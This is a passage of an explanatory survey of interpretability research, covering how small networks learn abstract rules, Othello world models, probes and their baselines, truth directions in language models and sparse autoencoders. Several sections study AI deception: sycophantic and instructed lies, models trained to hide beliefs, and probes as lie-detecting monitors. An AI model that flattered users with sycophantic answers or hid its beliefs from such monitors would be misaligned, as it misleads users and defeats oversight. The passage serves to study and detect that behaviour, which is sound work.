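Each prompt had five tokens. The first three were an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the last two began a second example that the network had to complete. After "cup, fox, cup, pen, sky" the right answer is "pen", and after "cup, fox, fox, pen, sky" it is "sky". Each real prompt used four different arbitrary tokens, drawn at random so that no token gave a clue to the rule. The main network was a transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and around 90 million weights.

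In the trained network, three attention heads in an early layer are mainly responsible for recognising the pattern. At the third token, they attend to whichever earlier token matches it, the first for ABA and the second for ABB. Li and Webb compared the heads' outputs across many prompts and found them similar whenever the rule was the same, even when the tokens differed. They also copied activations between prompts that follow different rules but have the same third token, such as "13, 49, 49" and "49, 13, 49". This changed the network's answers, and the identity of the third token cannot explain the change. Other researchers had found such heads, called symbol abstraction heads, in large language models.

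The network then applies the rule to the last two tokens. Early layers hold each of these tokens in a part of the activation space that corresponds to its role, A or B. Later layers perform a rule-dependent rotation that moves the right token to where the output layer reads it. Li and Webb found support for this by training probes on ABA prompts and testing them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. The probes tracked a token's role perfectly in the first five layers, and tracked whether the token was the answer in the last five.

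The main experiment swaps the roles. Let e_A be the average activation at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and e_B the average over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Because the tokens are the same, they cancel out in the difference, and what remains is the rule. For a new ABA prompt, Li and Webb change the activation z at the third token, in every layer at once, to

z − e_A + e_B

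If the network represents the rule as a role independent of the tokens, it should now answer "sky" to "cup, fox, cup, pen, sky". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate is evidence of both invariance and use, because one vector, averaged over other tokens, has to work on prompts with new tokens.

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

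| What varied | Flip rate with least diversity | Flip rate with most diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

The rise with the number of examples is the least surprising result, because the networks with 200 examples had memorised them and failed on new prompts. The experiment with tied tokens, in which some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B, is more informative. If every token is tied, the network can learn two lists and check which one contains the third token, without comparing any tokens. All these networks were almost perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, yet the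 flip rate fell as more tokens were tied. When Li and Webb swapped the two lists at test time, networks trained on fully tied data failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but succeeded with a much larger one, presumably because comparing tokens is easier to learn than thousands of separate roles.

The effect of the number of rules is harder to interpret because pattern length changed too. The two-rule condition used patterns of three tokens, and the ten-rule condition used patterns of five, such as ABCBA.

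A flip rate of zero is also weaker evidence than a flip rate of 100 per cent. Networks with only 50 tokens solved new prompts, and Li and Webb infer that these networks relied on simple token statistics. But the intervention tests one position and one fixed vector, so a network could follow a general rule and still have a flip rate of zero if it compared the tokens at a later position or encoded the rule differently for different tokens.

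Li and Webb measured these rates when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they continued to train the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. This resembles grokking, except that the answers to new prompts were already right, so only an internal measurement could reveal the change. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0 per cent when it first became accurate, and needed about 6.5 times as much training before the rate rose. Unexpectedly, a two-layer network with about half a million weights already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it became accurate, though it took longer to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb's explanation is that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

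They also tested whether the transformer design is responsible. With a vocabulary of 10,000, they removed the sharing of feed-forward weights between positions, made queries, keys and values identical, or replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent after either of the first two changes and was about 90 per cent after the third. A multilayer perceptron, which has feed-forward layers but no attention, also reached 100 per cent in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

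This result weakens Marcus's argument that simple networks cannot acquire operations over variables, since he had roughly this type of network in mind. It doesn't refute him, because his networks failed on a value that an output unit had never had to produce, whereas Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens that the networks had seen in training. The intervention is also less precise in a perceptron, where it changes the entire hidden vector because there are no separate positions. How the perceptron carries out the task is still unknown.

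A second task gave similar results. The network had to link each name to its attribute, for example by answering "tall" after the sequence "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". Swapping the vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" changed the answer in 100 per cent of cases when no tokens were tied to roles, and in 44 per cent when all tokens were.

### A board that the network never saw

The board game Othello requires a network to keep track of much more than patterns of three tokens do. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the position.

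In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and its task was to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

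The researchers then looked for the state of the board in the network's activations. A small non-linear probe got the state of a square wrong in 1.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for positions that no legal game can reach.

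Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes can also read the board if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. These labels are more abstract than colour because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. They also made editing much simpler, since adding the direction for "mine" at a square was enough to turn a disc over. After an edit, the network's list of legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors (wrong or missing moves) for the new board, compared with 2.72 for its original predictions.

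The board is therefore a real internal variable, but the network computes it in a messy way. In 2024 another group traced how the network updates particular squares and found many local rules. One rule is that if a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The group also counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these arrangements, they found a neuron in the middle layers that almost perfectly detected a small set of arrangements that included it.

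This way of finding legal moves is fractured by Kumar and colleagues' definition. But updating the board move by move can take 60 sequential steps, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the checking in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a long list of local checks to someone who could observe only the processor.

The network doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the complete board can be read. Editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, so it seems to use both shortcuts and the board.

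OthelloGPT is also less reliable than its error rate of 0.01 per cent suggests, because that figure counts only its top prediction. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during a game, to about 7 per cent near the end. Linear probes on the network's activations could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation, namely playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and playing out of turn. So the activations contain information about legality that the output does not fully reflect.

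The training data also matter. When Li and colleagues trained a network on about 140,000 games by human players instead of random games, the error rate was 5.17 per cent. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. A network trained on random games did not have this flaw. This fits Li and Webb's finding about diversity, but the collection of human games was also far smaller, which could also explain the difference.

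### Two games in one network

A network that plays only one game can't show whether its representation of the board is separate from that game's rules and notation. So Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each transformer on two games. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own.

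When the games used the same names for the squares, the network represented the board in largely the same way for each game. The probe directions for normal Othello and for the variant with fewer colour changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. For the game with disappearing discs, the similarity to normal Othello was about 0.67. Even in that game, directions from normal Othello worked nearly as well for editing the board representation as the game's own directions. This is evidence that the network reuses one representation for two sets of rules.

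In another variant, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The similarity between the two sets of directions was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after they applied the best-fitting rotation. Random directions aligned in the same way reached 0.68. A single rotation of the full activations, fitted on other games, also turned predictions for one notation into good predictions for the other at almost any layer.

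Chawla and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is abstract and not tied to surface form. That is true of the geometry, but the network uses different activations for the same board in each notation. The two versions have the same internal arrangement, and an observer needs the rotation to translate between them, so the network fails the stricter standard of invariance. Chawla and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which boards for different vocabularies lined up only if the vocabularies shared some tokens. Natural languages share names, numerals and punctuation, which may make it easier for a language model to use one representation for all of them.

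### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits acquires anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

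The researchers tested how the network learns something new, rather than searching its activations, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They trained it further on a small set of examples from a different task, then examined how it generalised to other cases. A network that organises orbits by the quantities in Newton's theory (masses, relative positions and velocities) should make similar predictions for two orbits that are alike in these quantities, but this network often made different ones.

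Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The task was solvable, since a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

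They applied the same idea to Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether two games that reach the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71, so the training had not helped on this measure. It did help four other network designs, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

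The inductive bias probe's results are compatible with the experiments in which researchers edited the network's representation of the board. Those experiments show that the network uses this representation for the task it was trained on, predicting moves. It can do so and still fail to build on the representation when it learns a new task from a few examples, which is what the probe tests.

The result on orbits depends on how the researchers set up the problem. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Neighbouring positions therefore started with unrelated vectors, and even after training, a linear formula could recover only 86 per cent of the variation in position. Without accurate positions, the network could not compute distances or the forces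 that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task with one planet per orbit. They gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. A network with access to the previous 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited it to the two latest positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

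The network that represented ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training it to predict positions therefore did not favor Newton's account. The network given two positions had few ways to predict the next one without computing the force, since the next position is a straight continuation of the last two plus a correction proportional to the force. Finding the force in its activations shows that it computes this correction. Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test, so it is still unknown whether such a network would reuse the force in a new task.

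Li and Webb conclude that data matter more than architecture, but here a change to the architecture determined what the network represented. Both results can hold if training tends to find the easiest solution to reach that is good enough for the task. Lists of tokens work poorly when the patterns are more varied, as does fitting ellipses when the network can see less of the past.

### From small networks to large ones

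Experiments on small networks can show what is possible, but not how often language models form general concepts. They do give researchers specific things to look for, such as numbers represented as points on a circle and attention heads that track roles, and a reason to check more than a model's answers.

The details of these findings may not carry over to large language models. The addition network could use all its capacity for one task, while a language model has to use the same weights for many. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer, and their measures of progress apply only to that algorithm. Li and Webb's transformers developed heads that recognise a pattern, but not the other kinds of head that large language models use to apply it. They suspect that this would require more varied rules, but have not tested it.

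Greater size could either help or hinder a network in forming general concepts. In Li and Webb's experiment, the larger network, unlike the smaller one, went through a long phase without the symbolic mechanism. A large language model has much more room for statistical shortcuts, but its data are also far more varied, and these experiments don't show which difference has the greater effect.

Findings about grokking are particularly hard to transfer to language models. The addition network was trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. As *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains, a language model is usually trained on its text about once, and that text is a mixture from many fields, with repetitions and gaps. Training can therefore be finished with some examples before it reaches others, so there is no single moment when the model has memorised everything but not yet generalised.

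*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tried to get around this problem with small language models of 35 to 130 million weights. It divided test sentences for five grammatical phenomena by how much related material the models had seen in training. The models became accurate on the more familiar group first and on the less familiar group later. This looks like delayed generalisation, but the less familiar group is not new in the way that an unused pair of numbers is, because the models may already have met the same grammatical rule in other sentences.

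## Probes: reading a concept from activations, with truth as the test case

Researchers usually have to pick a concept and search a language model's activations for it, and their standard tool is a probe. Truth is a demanding test case because a general representation of it would have to cover statements about geography, arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary. Such a representation might also help researchers detect when a model's output contradicts its internal state.

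### Training and testing a probe

To look for truth in a model's activations, researchers collect sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and label each +1 if true and −1 if false. They run every sentence through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activation h from one layer at one position, often the last token.

They set some of the sentences aside and fit the probe to the rest. A linear probe is a readout, which gives a sentence the score w · h + b. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, chooses w and b to minimise

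average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is the label. The first term is small when true sentences get high scores and false ones get low scores. The second discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A simpler method takes w to be the average activation of the true sentences minus that of the false ones.

Finally, the researchers use the probe to score the sentences they set aside. Many report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the sentences almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

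### What a high score can hide

A high score shows that the probe can predict the labels from the activations, but the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading out something the network had learned. With enough training data, a flexible probe can learn nearly any task from activations that merely identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language network from 2018, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

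In an invented example, two probes sort words into nouns and verbs, and 900 of the 1,000 test words also occurred in training. Probe A gets 960 words right on the real task and 620 on the control task, so its selectivity is 96 − 62 = 34 points. Probe B gets 965 and 930 right, so its selectivity is 96.5 − 93 = 3.5 points. A probe that had perfectly memorised the training words would get about 950 control words right, the 900 familiar ones and half of the others by guessing. Probe B is therefore close to a lookup table, and its slightly higher score on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations than probe A's score.

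Hewitt and Liang's actual results for ELMo's first layer show the same pattern:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 96.6 per cent accurate, slightly less than those on the first, but they were more selective (31.4 points).

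*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task simply memorises each word's tag. A more basic limit on probes is that no activation contains more information about a property than the input text does, so a successful probe shows at most that the model has made the information easier to extract.

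A control probe is only useful if it can use the same shortcut that the real probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a given state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying early states succeeded more often than copying late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

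### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. A scan measures so many places that an analysis will find some that match the pictures by chance unless it corrects for the number of comparisons.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one experiment, they trained linear probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than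 the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

This is because a random network's average activation still depends on which words the review contains, and a probe may be able to classify the review from just a word like "awful". The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT has a concept of sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks one.

The comparison with random networks is a standard statistical test. If n of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

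p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

When none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The best baseline depends on the claim. To test whether a small model, Pythia 160M, represents where places are, Méloux and colleagues kept its trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe could already predict latitude and longitude from the token vectors alone, with an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38. With the trained layers, R² was slightly higher than with the token vectors alone and clearly higher than with random layers. The trained layers therefore do add something, but their raw score also reflects information that was already in the token vectors. Other baselines include shuffled labels, which show how well a probe can fit noise, and partially trained versions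 of the same model.

Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that several explanations can fit the same data. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output stays correct, so they may conclude that A produces it alone. If they had switched off A instead, they might have concluded the same about B. To rule out both conclusions, they can set each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output changes to 1 each time, so both units affect it. Researchers should therefore identify the rival explanations before they choose an experiment.

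A random network is only one baseline for a probe, and often a weak one. A probe for truth might easily beat it while only detecting how familiar a sentence sounds. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 has achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor. Garg re-examined four well-known claims, that language models represent geography, truth and their users' demographics, and that an Othello network represents the board. Some claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained the probe results behind others.

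### Truth and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early truth-probing methods, by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues, and found that they did not generalise in very basic ways, for instance to statements containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may detect that the two names are associated, and so wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

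Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reached a more favourable conclusion for the larger LLaMA-2 models. They included datasets in which false statements tend to be more probable than true ones. Truth and the log probability that the 70B model gave a sentence had a correlation of 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country, but −0.63 for the negated versions. The correlation turns negative because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets, so the successful truth probes cannot have been reading likelihood alone.

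In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish words as true or false. The 7B model's activations clustered by surface details, such as whether a sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", while in the 70B model the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

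They also tested whether the models use these directions. They asked each model to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added or subtracted a probe's direction while the model processed the end of the statement. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference between averages, computed from city statements and their negations, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as accurately. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel out other features, which helps it classify statements but makes its direction less effective for changing the model's answers.

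However, the direction from likely to unlikely text also had a substantial effect in the 13B model (0.70 and 0.54), even though it was a poor classifier of truth. Truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 in the statements used for this test, so the intervention could not separate them well. The evidence that the models use a representation of truth is therefore weaker than the evidence that probes can read one across topics. Marks and Tegmark also concede that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

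Later work found that the problem with "not" depends on depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements. This is the cross-condition test from neuroscience, with "not" as the condition. The early layers have the geometry in which the truth direction reverses when the condition changes.

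*Truth is Universal* proposed that models use two truth directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. It reported 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements with a classifier designed to handle negation. Poulis and colleagues found that this account fits layer 12, the layer *Truth is Universal* examined, where each direction explained about a third of the truth-related variation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38 per cent and the general one about 10 per cent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two directions thus seem to be a stage in the computation, in which the model first links Paris with France and only later accounts for "not".

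Poulis and colleagues found other limits. Truth became readable much later for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as one about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Just instructing the model to assess correctness changed the probe directions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that earlier sentences often affect the probe's output even when they should have no bearing on the statement's truth.

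*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason why a truth direction forms even though the training data has no labels for truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it tracks whether the text has been accurate so far. A one-layer transformer trained on such data memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

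### Correct answers and unfamiliar wording

The studies above concern statements that researchers gave to a model. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, instead tried to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Their main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and seven sets of questions, on topics from general knowledge to biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between three sets that test recall of facts, but performance dropped sharply for most other combinations. Neither a single probe trained on six sets nor any weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one set, worked well on the seventh.

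The angles between the probes fit this pattern. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes for two of the general-knowledge sets, which transferred well to each other, had one above 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use as few of the activation's 3,584 numbers as possible, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15 per cent of them. Still, not every pair with a cosine below 0.5 should be called "orthogonal". A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of this size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

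These results count against using a single probe to flag wrong answers, but they do not refute Marks and Tegmark. A model that has learned a false claim may well represent its wrong answer as true. Whether an answer is correct depends on what the model has learned, and the signs of a missing fact may differ from the signs of a calculation error.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) challenge general truth representations more directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They rewrote statements with typos, extra punctuation, negation or the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. Unlike in most earlier studies, the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of altered text, so a low score cannot be due to a probe's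 failure to transfer from one kind of text to another.

On simple true or false statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96 with the original wording and fell as the wording became less familiar. The same happened with ten models from four families and on three harder sets of questions. The decline was roughly four times as steep on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as on the simple statements. It also occurred on MMLU questions the model answered correctly in their original wording. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and possibly less so.

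Haller and colleagues conclude that knowledge in these models is shallow and tied to wording. But some of the decline may occur because the altered text contains less information. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and then changed the data. A probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about 80 per cent of the available information. Typos can also remove information, for example by making a name unrecognisable. This explanation fits the changes in word order less well. Even if a retrained probe succeeded on altered text, that would not establish invariance, because it might be using a different direction from the original probe.

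### General and specific directions side by side

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile these findings. A model may contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in several and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on a single domain can mix all three kinds, so its failure in other domains doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction.

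Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled statements of five kinds: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built a set of sycophantic lies by asking the model science questions, then asking again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5 per cent of cases. In another set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then broke the instruction, and they counted it as the lie.

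Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the set with the inverted instruction. A probe trained on all domains together did well on each domain. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist.

But the joint probe cannot be detecting factual truth alone. A factually true statement counts as a lie in the inverted set and as honest in the others, so a probe that works on all of them must also use information about the instruction. It may detect honesty in a broader sense, or it may combine several narrower cues.

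Lies that differ from a detector's training examples remain a practical problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt induced the lies, all four worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hide a belief. Only the detector based on the models' written reasoning still worked well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

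To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues used a form of erasure. They trained a probe on all domains and took its direction v, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (h · v)v

which removes everything along v, so the next probe has to use something else. By repeating this, they obtained several perpendicular directions. The first classified between 85 and 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions, and then others shared by groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. The new directions were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others.

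A second method, LEACE, erased all linear information about the truth of one kind of statement, and the probes were then retrained. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that some truth directions are shared by several kinds of statement but not by all.

These scores make the evidence for the specific directions look stronger than it is. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, for example by inserting "not" or changing a number. A direction that works in only one domain might therefore track how the false statements in that domain were written rather than whether a statement is true. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain such cues.

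Their analysis also casts doubt on arguments from angles. The ordinary cosine between two probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, even for some that transferred almost perfectly. They therefore used a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take two invented probes, (1, 3) and (1, −3), and activations whose first number has a variance of 100 and whose second has a variance of 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look opposed. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

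The weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, the result shows that a small ordinary cosine, such as those Azizian and colleagues report, is weak evidence that two tasks share nothing. It does not affect their finding of poor transfer, which they measured directly.

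Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical ones) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but did not test whether it causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

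Finally, they tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added each direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its choice. The test also favoured the specific directions, since many of them came from factual statements like those in the questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered the ratio more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general truth direction may be a sum of specific ones that a probe can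 read but the model does not use. Such a direction could help people monitor a model without giving them a way to make it more truthful.

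## Single neurons and learned dictionaries of features

Researchers can start from a network's smallest parts, its neurons, and ask what each one responds to, instead of searching for a chosen concept with a probe.

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a cell in a patient's brain that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name. Gabriel Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to pictures of the word "spider". Others each respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular public figure. These images have very little in common as pixels, so the neurons respond to the subject largely regardless of how it is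 depicted. Because CLIP reads words in pictures, it is also easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are harder to describe. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

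The most common explanation is superposition, in which concepts share neurons because their directions overlap. For example, an invented layer with two neurons could represent three concepts, "bridge", "sadness" and "tax". Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. To recover each concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and sets negative results to zero.

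If a text is only about a bridge, the activation is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the text is about both a bridge and sadness, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts get a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The network therefore makes errors only when concepts occur together, and most pairs of concepts rarely do. But neither neuron has a single meaning. The second, for example, is positive for sadness and negative for taxes.

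If networks store concepts this way, looking at neurons one by one is misleading, and researchers need a method to recover the three directions from the activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features. For an activation x, the SAE computes how active each feature i is and then adds up the features' directions d in proportion:

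fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

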